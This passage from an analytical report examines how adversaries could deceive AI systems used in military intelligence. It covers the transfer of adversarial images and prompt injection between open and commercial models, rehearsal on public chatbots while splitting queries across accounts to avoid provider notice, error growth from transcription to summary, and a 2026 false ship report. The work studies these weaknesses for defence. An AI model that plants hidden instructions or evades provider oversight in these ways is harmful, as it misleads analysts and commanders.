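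*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews earlier research that found the same problem in classifiers of satellite images. But these experiments with commercial models changed image files, and printed patterns lose much of their effect outdoors. The method suits pictures that the deceiver posts online for the collector to copy, because the deceiver controls every pixel. Even then, a website may weaken the changes by resizing or compressing the pictures.

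### Text transfers less reliably

Text is harder to transfer than images. *SEP-Attack* (2026) attributes this partly to the different ways in which models split text into tokens.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) computed strings of near-random characters that made a small open model, Qwen3-4B, follow an instruction hidden in a document. They then took the successful cases and tried the same strings on other models. The strings worked 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better of two types of string worked 7.7 percent of the time.

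Testing directly on GPT-5 and rewriting the hidden instruction after each response worked better than relying on the surrogate. It succeeded about 4.5 percent of the time, and one version succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30 percent of the tasks. For text of this kind, access to the actual commercial model helps a deceiver more than full knowledge of an open one.

Instructions written in ordinary language transfer better, but mostly from resistant models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern. Attacks discovered on GPT-5 transferred 82.5 percent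 of the time on average, and those discovered on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, 39.1 percent.

The gap between open and closed models therefore limits what a deceiver can learn from an open one. The contest's full set of attacks succeeded 53 percent of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.5. If almost any hidden instruction works on the open model, success there is weak evidence that an attack will work on a stronger target. Open and closed models overlap in how easily pictures fool them. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the open GLM-4.6V was fooled most often, at 87 percent, but the open Gemma 3 was fooled only 28 percent of the time, less than any commercial model.

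Even rehearsing on an exact copy of the collector's model would leave some doubt about whether the deception would work. Many of the contest's successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them against the same model, because a language model's response can vary from one run to the next.

### When the collector uses the same model

GenAI.mil now offers Pentagon versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. Anyone can open an account with the public versions. Obis (2026) wrote in May, in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, that it was unclear when commercial models would reach the Pentagon's classified networks.

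If the military version of a model has the same weights as the public one, it inherits the same errors, so the deceiver can rehearse on a close copy of the real target. Outsiders don't know how closely the versions match. The collector can change the model or the system around it, and some of these changes help much more than others.

Private fine-tuning gives limited protection when the parent model is public. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested image classifiers that developers could have built from public parent models. Attacks computed on the parent alone were generally more effective than attacks by someone with limited knowledge of the finished classifier. The study covered 352 models from 21 families, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes it. Fine-tuning can also make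 a model easier to attack. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) found this in language models trained further on specialized material. These results apply to open parents. Someone who can only send questions to a closed commercial parent can't compute its gradient.

The instructions that a collector gives its model can matter more. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes testing a model with attacks that people had written to beat other models. About 7 percent succeeded. The model had been given two separate warnings against following planted instructions. Removing both raised the rate to 25.4 percent, while either one alone kept it near 7 percent. A deceiver who rehearses on a public chatbot can't see the collector's warnings, so the real success rate may be several times lower than the rehearsed one.

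Preprocessing, which changes the input before the model receives it, can defeat a rehearsed image but may make the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme form, shuffling each picture's pixels in a secret order. Attacks became much less effective no matter how much the attacker knew, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percent. Another defense was to split the training data three ways, train a model on each part, and keep two of the models in reserve in case someone stole the first. Under the black-box attack, each of these models was 10 to 12 percent accurate, compared with 18 percent for one model trained on all the data, so the reserve would be worth having only if theft was likely.

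A new model version can also make a rehearsal less reliable. The contest's attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the set included attacks that Dziemian and colleagues had chosen for their success against the older model. The drop is still large, and a collector that upgrades benefits from it without knowing that anyone was rehearsing. A collector that keeps an old version for stability gives the deceiver more time.

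Not knowing which model the collector uses is less of a problem for a deceiver with pictures than with text. Someone who sent the pictures from Yuan and colleagues' test to one of the three commercial models in the table, chosen at random, would succeed about 57 percent of the time. That is good enough for posting hundreds of false pictures on social media, where a failure does the deceiver little harm because the change is hard to see, but it is too low to rely on for hiding a single launcher.

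### What providers can see

A deceiver who rehearses on a downloaded model leaves no record with any provider, but the provider of a commercial model could notice one account sending a series of similar documents with hidden instructions. The search that Hofer and colleagues ran against GPT-5 could try roughly a hundred variants of a text for each task. They also used commercial models to write the variants. One of these, a smaller OpenAI model, initially refused or returned nothing usable in about 47 percent of cases, and changes to the setup reduced this to about 23 percent.

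Rehearsing with pictures leaves less evidence. The deceiver can compute the changes to each picture on open models and use the commercial one only for a final check, which takes one query per picture and looks like an ordinary request for a description. Splitting the checks among many accounts would make them harder to connect.

If a provider notices the rehearsal, it may also learn what the deceiver wants to hide or have others believe, for example from a picture of a disguised launcher or a false story about a particular unit. A foreign state that rehearses on an American company's model therefore risks showing its deception to the United States before using it. U.S. intelligence would benefit only if the provider recognized the material's importance and passed it on.

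## How errors grow from transcription to summary

A deceiver with no model to practice on can still benefit from mistakes the collector's models make, because one mistranscribed word can become a false statement in a report.

### One call

Suppose the collector watching the naval port records a call in which one man says of a truck driver, "Orlyov might bring the pumps on Thursday."

Orlov is a much more common name than Orlyov, so the speech recognizer gives Orlov a probability of 60 percent and Orlyov 30 percent. It writes "Orlov" and discards the alternative. Translation and extraction add no mistakes. Linking software then finds a Captain Orlov who commands a frigate in the port and estimates a 70 percent chance that he is the man in the call. This is above its threshold, so it adds the call to his file. Finally, a language model summarizes the day's records and writes, "Captain Orlov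 will deliver pumps on Thursday."

If the scores are accurate and "might" meant an even chance, the probability that this sentence is true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 percent. The analyst sees a plain statement with no numbers. The captain's file now also connects him with pumps, which makes the software more likely to link him to the next call about pumps.

### Four steps at 95 percent

If four steps each preserve 95 percent of the facts they receive, such as who will bring the pumps, and their errors are independent, 81 percent of the facts (0.95⁴) remain correct after all four. At 90 percent accuracy per step, 66 percent do. Developers usually measure speech recognition by the word, which is an easier standard to meet. If each word independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, a 20-word sentence has only a 36 percent chance of containing no wrong words.

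In practice, errors tend to fall on the same items, because a problem such as an engine running near the phone makes a call hard for every step. More than 81 percent of items may therefore escape damage. Later steps also repair some mistakes. If each step fixed a fifth of the errors it received, 86 percent of items would be right at the end. Other effects lower accuracy. Developers often measure a step's accuracy on clean text, and the step does worse on garbled text. A wrong link can also damage correct records, as it did with the captain's file.

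In *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech*, Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025) had a language model revise names in transcripts of university lectures, using its general knowledge and the surrounding words. This cut word errors in names by up to 30 percent. But lectures mention terms and people that often appear in a language model's training data. When a name is less common, the model's preference for familiar names could turn a correctly transcribed Orlyov into Orlov.

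*VākQA* (2026) tested spoken questions in Telugu, an Indian language with relatively little training data. Replacing correct transcripts with machine transcripts made 11.9 percent of the answers worse and 4.8 percent better. In one case the recognizer replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the model answered "heat" when the right answer was "fungus". Translation did more harm than recognition. It lowered the average answer score from 3.63 to 2.74 even when the transcript was perfect. Systems that used both machine recognition and machine translation scored between 2.44 and 2.80.

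An extra step can even help. *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025) found that a language model scored children's stories better after machine translation into English, and that poor transcripts did little harm. A judgment about a whole story can be right even when many words are wrong, but one wrong word can misidentify the man with the pumps.

### Measurements on telephone calls

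The closest public equivalent to an intelligence pipeline comes from *SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at RTX BBN Technologies, part of an American defense company. They ran recorded telephone calls in four languages through speech recognition and translation, then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write 200-word summaries. For each call, they listed the most important facts in a human translation and counted how many appeared in the summary. The table gives the results in percent. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

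| Language | Word error rate | Facts covered, human translation | Facts covered, machine translation | Facts covered, machine transcript and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50 | 28 | 22 | 17 |
| Mandarin | 34 | 40 | 36 | 35 |
| Russian | 34 | 50 | 43 | 37 |
| Spanish | 23 | 40 | 34 | 28 |

The two machine steps together reduced coverage by between 13 percent (Mandarin) and 40 percent (Arabic), less than the reduction of nearly half the paper's text describes. Mandarin and Russian had the same word error rate, but Russian lost twice as much coverage. Summarizing the call lost more information than transcription errors did, since even summaries of the human translations left out at least half of the listed facts.

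The summaries also became vaguer. In one Spanish call, a man named Carlos drove the speaker on a visit. Given the human translation, GPT-4o wrote that Carlos had received no assistance. Given the machine translation, it wrote that he was not getting much attention. When the transcript was also machine-made, it wrote that Carlos himself lacked interest.

Despite such errors, Sung and colleagues report that 92 to 95 percent of the statements in the final summaries were true to the call. This figure is probably too high, because their checking model, when tested on whole conversations, accepted about 60 percent of the statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Some of the annotators' labels were doubtful, but most of the checker's mistakes involved swapped speakers or wrong tenses, which can make a victim look like a culprit or a planned event look like one that has already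 happened.

*Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) found that summaries of English meetings became significantly worse only when the word error rate passed about 20 percent. The error rates for all four languages in the telephone test were above that. The meetings used synthetic voices, so real speech might be harder. The study also corrected one type of word at a time and measured the benefit relative to the number of corrections. Names were usually the most valuable words to fix, and verbs were among the least valuable.

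Errors on names barely affect word error rate, the standard measure of speech recognition. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of English dictation, one commercial system's error rate was 9.7 percentage points higher on names than on other words. Only 183 of the 10,776 words were names, so this added about 0.2 points to its overall error rate. A collector who chooses the recognizer with the lowest word error rate may therefore not get the one that is best at names.

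Extraction adds its own errors. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), systems that transcribe first and then extract names wrongly marked words as names 3.5 to 4 times as often as single models that did both jobs, even when the transcript was correct.

There is less evidence on how often a wrong name leads to the wrong person. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) matched names from transcripts of public meetings to American voter records. Among 1,300 speakers, a language model supplied names for 128 whom a human assistant had been unable to name. Of the 92 names with more than one word, 22 matched a voter. The paper describes harmful false matches as rare, which is reasonable when the aim is to show who speaks at meetings. An intelligence database may hold many spellings and aliases for each person, so a false name has more chances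 to match, and a single match can put someone under suspicion.

### One model or several

A cascade uses one model to transcribe speech and another to translate the transcript, while an end-to-end system translates speech directly with a single model. Cascades have often done better, even though end-to-end systems have no transcript to carry errors into the translation. Cascades won the 2025 round of the main annual contest in speech translation, according to *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026). In *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025), a cascade beat the new end-to-end models from English to German. The study names a lack of training data as a limitation. End-to-end models learn from speech paired with its translation, which is scarce, while a cascade can learn recognition and translation from separate collections.

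This should make cascades safer for languages with little data, and *Hearing to Translate* (2025) cites research in which direct systems struggled with such languages. However, *Ti-Audio* (2026) describes a single model built for Tibetan dialects that translated speech better than both cascades and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *CV-18 NER* (2026) also found that single models did better than cascades at extracting names and similar terms from Arabic speech, with an error rate of 37.0 for the best single model and 51.3 for the best cascade. The single model could sometimes recognize a person's name by its sound even when it misspelled it.

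A collector that can afford to train a model for one language may therefore do better without a cascade. But it would lose the transcript, which lets an analyst see whether a mistake came from transcription or translation.

### How "might" becomes "will"

Translation and summary can both remove doubt that the speaker expressed. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to reword sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports while keeping the meaning. Like intelligence reports, X-ray reports make cautious statements about one particular case. A sixth model compared how certain each original sentence and its rewording sounded. Its judgments agreed with the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did.

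Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 percent of sentences more certain after one rewording and 40 percent after five. Larger models did not consistently do better. Setting a model to always choose the most likely word, which a developer might do to get repeatable results, made the distortion worse. All the texts were in English, so the effect in a translated call could be larger or smaller.

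Instructions help a little. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, avoid inventing content and keep the original certainty, the share of reworded scientific sentences with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 percent. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often. A general request for accuracy may not help, since *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that such requests made summaries overgeneralize more.

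Repeated summarizing also removes the information an analyst would use to judge a claim. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 successive calls to the same model, asking it each time to share the important parts. About nine of 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 calls. Names and places tended to last, while quotations, expressions of doubt and attributions disappeared. Readers rated the final versions as more credible than the originals. A report that quotes a summary of a summary goes through the same process, though with fewer than 100 steps.

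Repeated translation can change facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used small language models to translate English articles into another language and back again. On news articles, factual accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. In one article, a lorry's load had wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced by ten round trips through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. A collector normally translates a call only once, so these results are better evidence that translation can distort facts than of how much it does so in practice.

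### Which step a deceiver would choose

Speech recognition is the most attractive target because the speaker controls the sound and every later step depends on the transcript. Attacking it also doesn't require computed noise, which did not survive a radio link in RAND's test.

Speaking in dialect can help hide a call's content, because the other person understands it while the recognizer may not. *Whisper* (2026), which tested the speech model of that name on basketball commentary, attributed 22 percent of recognition errors to accent or dialect. A garbled transcript tends to produce a bland summary, which gives an analyst little reason to open the recording. The protection lasts only until the collector trains a recognizer on that dialect, and heavy use gives the collector more recordings to train on.

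Ambiguous names can cause errors in the linking step. The same study attributed 35 percent of errors to names that became similar-sounding words, such as "Kristaps Porzingis" becoming "Christmas Por Zingas". People who call each other by very common names, or by names that are also ordinary nouns, can cause such errors without any equipment. A translator may translate the name Wolf as the word for the animal, so a search for the man finds nothing. Using a known person's name could attach a call to the wrong file.

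Code words can make a summary misleading even when every step is accurate. If two men call a shipment of fuel "the wedding", the summary will mention a wedding. A human listener may also be fooled, but may notice that nobody names the couple or that the men mention a tanker. A 200-word summary is likely to drop those details.

These methods work much better for concealing information than for planting a falsehood, because a speaker can't predict which wrong word the recognizer will produce. Someone who wants the collector to believe a specific lie should state it clearly in the standard language and use full names, so that it reaches the summary intact.

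### Passing doubt forward

The obvious remedy is for each step to pass on its alternatives and scores as well as its best answer. The linking software would then have searched for Orlyov too, and might have found the truck driver. The summary could have read, "Someone, possibly Captain Orlov, might bring pumps." The drawback is that two readings at each of four steps produce 16 versions of every item, so the software has to discard most of them along the way.

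Experiments with alternative transcripts show modest gains. In *Improving Multilingual ASR in the Wild Using Simple N-best Re-ranking* (2024), software chose among transcripts that assumed different languages. Choosing between two candidates gave 61 percent of the accuracy improvement from choosing among ten for one speech model, and 75 percent for another. In *Blending LLMs into Cascaded Speech Translation* (2024), Koneru, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write a corrected transcript from several alternatives and then revise the translation. The word error rate fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the method did not help on recordings with background noise and overlapping speakers. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two contests in transcribing distant speech, calls the value of such corrections debatable when the recognizer is already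 strong.

All three use the alternatives to choose or write one better text, so the next step still receives a single answer. They therefore don't show whether an analyst who saw "Orlov or Orlyov" would judge the call more accurately. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (2025) reviews research suggesting that confidence scores also become less reliable as transcripts get worse, which is when a collector needs them most.

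The summary would also have to keep the scores. If the doubt is expressed in the text, a language model can remove it while rewording. Ordinary software could instead copy the scores into a separate field beside each sentence, where the model can't change them, along with a link to the relevant seconds of the recording. Checking the summary against the transcript wouldn't catch the wrong name, because "Orlov" appears in the transcript too. The link lets an analyst hear the original name, provided that someone on the staff understands the language.

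## How a wrong output spreads into reports and decisions

The false sentence about Captain Orlov does little harm while it stays on one analyst's screen. According to CNN, a similar mistake reached American commanders in the spring of 2026 and led them to prepare to send troops aboard a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) revealed that, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

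Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. The system combined public information with signals intelligence from classified databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had helped produce it, and found the mistake. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

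This account rests on sources CNN did not name. Four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were planning to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

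CNN also could not learn what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge how bad the mistake was. A human specialist might have hesitated too if the cargo was industrial pumps that a uranium plant could also use, but if it was furniture, the chatbot failed completely. None of the accounts suggests that anyone deceived the chatbot.

The false report about a ship would have sounded plausible because it fit what American officials had reason to expect. In November 2025, a US special operations team boarded a ship bound from China to Iran and seized parts potentially useful for conventional weapons, according to Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. On 19 April 2026, US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship that President Trump said contained "a gift from China", which Beijing denied, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift'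 for Iran* (2026).

### What a deceiver could use

The ship report shows how far a false claim can spread before anyone checks it. But the report was an accident, so it is not evidence that a deception would work.

Officers who receive an intelligence report seldom see the evidence behind it. They take the standard format as a sign that a trained person weighed the evidence and somebody reviewed the result. This was reasonable when only trained staff could produce such documents, but a language model can now put any paragraph into the format in seconds. A deceiver who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answer doesn't have to forge an official document, because the collector's own analyst will put the claim into a genuine one.

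Officials learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the report, so the report probably didn't explain clearly how the analyst had produced it. The CIA is still working out what such an explanation should contain. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The same article reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

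Daniel Suitor, an engineer at Legion Intelligence, a company that helps agencies adopt AI, wants a record of what the AI proposed, and what the analyst accepted or rejected, to stay attached to the work. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, he points out that an analyst who pastes part of a report into an AI system knows what the system did not receive, but the reviewer doesn't. Such a record would be more useful than an "AI-assisted" label, which would do little once most reports carried it. Suitor's employer has a commercial interest in rules requiring such records, but a reviewer with one could have seen at once that the claim about the cargo began with a chatbot.

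People are less likely to check outputs when they are rushed, and American officials have been asking for speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to all Pentagon staff and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes CIA Director John Ratcliffe as saying that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach". Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily.

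In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay for the CIA's journal, naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms reward speed and legibility until deeper understanding becomes harder to sustain, and that this rarely shows up as an immediate error. The Cipher Brief describes an analyst who gets machine-generated correlations in seconds, then waits hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources. That wait is when somebody might ask what a ship was carrying, though it looks like waste to a hurried office. A deceiver can discourage waiting by choosing an urgent subject, such as a ship that will soon reach port.

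Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single rule governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. A deceiver therefore needs to get a false claim past only one lax unit. If 20 units each independently had a 5 percent chance of passing on the same planted claim, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Commanders who received the resulting report wouldn't know which unit's standards it had met. A common rule would close that gap, but a deceiver who learned it would know what a false claim must satisfy in every unit.

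A deliberate falsehood would also be harder to catch at the last minute. Officials were able to stop the boarding because the intelligence behind the report did not support it. A deceiver would have planted false evidence, such as an entry in a public shipping record, and the same check might then have seemed to confirm the report.

### One claim counted three times

Planted evidence is more convincing when it seems to come from several sources. In circular reporting, one claim reaches analysts by several routes, and they count each appearance as independent confirmation.

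Suppose a deceiver puts a false story about a ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, on a local news site. A chatbot uses the story in an answer, which an American analyst turns into a report. An allied service's software collects the same story, and the ally sends its own report, citing only "a regional source". Then a collector intercepts a call in which a shipping agent repeats what he read. The file now holds an American report, an allied report and an intercept, all based on one web page.

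Say the analyst first thought there was a 1 percent chance that the ship carried such parts, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a story like this is five times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. If the analyst treats the three items as independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five for each:

odds after = (1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99

That is a probability of 56 percent. Each copy should multiply the odds by 1, because once the story is online the copies will appear whether or not it is true. The correct odds are therefore 5/99, a probability of just under 5 percent.

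| Items in the file | Estimate if all count as independent | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 3 | 56 percent | 5 percent |
| 4 | 86 percent | 5 percent |

If the ally had also sent someone to look at the cargo, its report would deserve extra weight. The analyst often can't tell whether it did, because services remove details about their sources before sharing a report. Language models further obscure the common origin by rewording the claim, and Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeated summarizing tends to strip out attributions. In the ship case, a reader who learned that the finding drew on both public information and signals intelligence could easily have taken them for two independent confirmations.

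News coverage of the ship is a mild example. The many outlets that a search turns up all repeat CNN, so together they add no evidence beyond CNN's four sources. Their accounts also differ in ways that could pass for separate reporting. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification of the cargo to the analyst, while most outlets blame the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report, while Ynetnews credits officials. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* describes the components as "nuclear arms on board".

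Deceivers used repetition long before chatbots existed. In *Misinformed*, a Marine Corps University article that deals with Iraq, Ferguson warns that American forces increasingly rely on open sources, and that analysts need to understand how others have exploited those sources to build false consensus in tense periods.

### Databases, recalls and warnings

A false report can stay in use after commanders have stopped acting on it. Analysts elsewhere may find it in a database and quote it, and search software may supply passages from it to a language model.

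In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had set the coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that had not been updated to show the school, according to Military Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators also found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that some of its systems did not exchange data. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, because the military would have chosen a known, fixed site like this one in advance. The strike is therefore poor evidence about AI, but it shows that people can act on an old entry even when a correction exists elsewhere.

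A service that discovers a false report can send a recall notice to everyone who received it. If 40 offices received the report, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of removing its copy and correcting everything based on it, the chance that all 40 succeed is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. A later summary may repeat the claim in other words without citing the original report, so the notice may not lead anyone to it. If an ally passed the report on, the service that wrote it may not know whom to notify. A model trained on the report may keep the error even after every copy is deleted, much as false labels can survive retraining.

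False claims spread into American intelligence reports and decisions well before analysts had chatbots. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that a defector who had described mobile biological weapons facilities in Iraq was a fabricator. The presidential commission on the prewar intelligence found in 2005 that his claims still appeared in the October 2002 national intelligence estimate and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

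Software could help by keeping a list of every product that used a given report, so that a recall reaches summaries and databases as well as the original. This is feasible inside one service, but allies are less likely to tell each other which products used a shared report.

Warning systems can amplify an error. They look for signs of an attack or another dangerous event and raise an alert when enough accumulate. After a false report about a ship, a collector may point more satellites and receivers at it. More sensors will produce more records of the ship, and software that counts records may rank it as increasingly suspicious. A 2020 opinion article in IEEE Spectrum raised the question of whether defense AIs could set off runaway reactions like the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused in stock markets. No public case shows this happening between military systems, but the ship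 incident came close to a human version. If American aircraft were in the air because of the false report, a Chinese observer who warned Beijing that the United States was preparing to board would have been right.

### Escalation, trust and attribution

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British Foreign Office published on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. Its premise is that researchers have focused on what military AI can do when it works and paid little attention to how it could be disrupted, so proposals for governing it rarely cover attacks.

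Escalation is the most direct risk in the ship case, since a boarding could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, argues that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even when it isn't part of a nuclear weapons system. The AI may leave leaders less time to decide, and a recommendation they can't examine may bias them toward acting. Both effects would help a deceiver who wants a hasty response.

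Commanders can trust a report too much or too little. If they believe a false one, they may board the wrong ship. If they then insist on a day's checking for every AI-assisted report, the crew of a ship that really carries weapons parts gains a day to unload them. Allies may also become slower to act on each other's warnings after a false report.

Attribution would be difficult because chatbots also make false claims when no one has deceived them. Investigators who found a false claim in a report would first have to establish whether anyone had planted it. A deceiver could pass off a planted claim as an ordinary error, and a government embarrassed by its own error could blame a foreign deceiver. A third country that could gain from a clash between the United States and China might also have planted the claim.

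### Whether the danger is new

Much of this could happen without AI, as it did with the Iraqi defector's claims. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, notes that some methods of attacking military AI are not unique to it. Zhang and colleagues raised doubts about hiding objects, but those doubts are less reassuring when applied to reports, because planting a false story requires neither a printed pattern nor knowledge of the model's weights.

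Those who see a new danger point to speed and the difficulty of defending AI systems. The European Leadership Network argues that attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, and that making a system more resilient often makes it perform worse. SIPRI leaves open whether military AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes them fundamentally.

The ship case fits the second description best. A careless analyst could have written the same false report by hand, but it would have taken longer, and the analyst might have noticed the gap in the evidence while writing. Shared mistakes are more likely to be a new problem. Several intelligence services may now rely on the same few models and so make the same errors, which would make an ally's agreement weaker evidence than it used to be.

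## Whether combining several sensors protects the analysis

Sensors that measure different things should be better checks on one another than two services that use the same model. A camera records light, an imaging radar records echoes, and a radio receiver records transmissions. A printed pattern that hides a launcher from the camera's detector does not change the launcher's radar echo or radio signals. Fusion combines the outputs of several sensors or sources into one judgment. The usual argument for it is that a deceiver must fool every sensor at once.

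Combining sensors protects the analysis only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons, each one looks at the target, and the combining rule gives enough weight to the sensors that haven't been fooled. The wrong rule can leave the collector worse off than a single sensor would. Suppose a deceiver hiding a launcher can beat any one of three sensors 70 percent of the time, independently, and a sensor that isn't fooled always finds the launcher. If one detection is enough for a report, the deceiver must beat all three sensors and succeeds 34 percent of the time (0.7³). If the collector requires two detections, the deceiver needs to beat only two sensors and succeeds 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent against a single sensor. The two-detection rule does help against a weaker deceiver who beats each sensor 30 percent of the time, because that deceiver then succeeds only 22 percent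 of the time.

### Three sensors and one launcher

Real sensors also make mistakes when nobody is deceiving them. Suppose 1 percent of the sites that a collector watches contain a launcher. A camera, a radar and a radio receiver each detect 90 percent of launchers and raise a false alarm at 5 percent of empty sites, and their errors are independent. A detection is then 0.9/0.05, or 18, times as likely at a launcher site as at an empty one. If all three sensors detect a launcher, Bayes' rule gives

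odds = (1/99) × 18 × 18 × 18 ≈ 59

This is a probability of about 98 percent.

Now the deceiver blinds the camera's detector with a pattern. The radar and the receiver still detect the launcher, but the camera's silence counts against it, because silence is only 0.1/0.95, or 0.105, times as likely at a launcher site as at an empty one:

odds = (1/99) × 18 × 18 × 0.105 ≈ 0.34

The probability drops to about 26 percent, even though two of the three sensors are working perfectly. A simple two-of-three vote would still report the launcher.

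The Bayesian calculation does badly here because it treats the camera's silence as an ordinary miss. If the collector allows a 20 percent chance that someone has blinded the camera when a launcher is present, the camera should be silent at 28 percent of launcher sites (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). The silence then multiplies the odds by 0.28/0.95, or 0.295, and the probability rises to about 49 percent. The two detections alone would give 77 percent.

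If two of the sensors always make the same errors, the correct figure for three detections is still 77 percent, because the third detection adds no information.

### Hiding and decoys call for different rules

A collector worried about hidden launchers should act on a detection by any one sensor, while one worried about decoys should wait for detections by several. The table applies three rules to 10,000 sites, 100 of which contain launchers, using the same error rates.

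| Detections required | Launchers found | Launchers found if the camera is blind | False alarms at empty sites | Chance of reporting a decoy that fools one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9 | 99 | 1,412 | 100 percent |
| Any two | 97 | 81 | 72 | 10 percent |
| All three | 73 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 percent |

The two-detection rule is a reasonable compromise when the collector doesn't know what to expect. A deceiver who learns the collector's rule can exploit it by hiding launchers from a collector who requires three detections, or by planting decoys for one who acts on a single detection.

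An empty site with a metal reflector and a small transmitter could also produce a radar detection, a radio detection and nothing on the camera, just like a launcher under a pattern. If the deceiver has left these decoys at 2 percent of empty sites, and they always trigger both sensors, the 26 percent probability falls to about 4 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the camera is blinded, the probability is about 10 percent. The result depends heavily on two guesses about the deceiver's habits, so the collector would learn more by having someone look at the camera's image.

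### RAND's case for fusion

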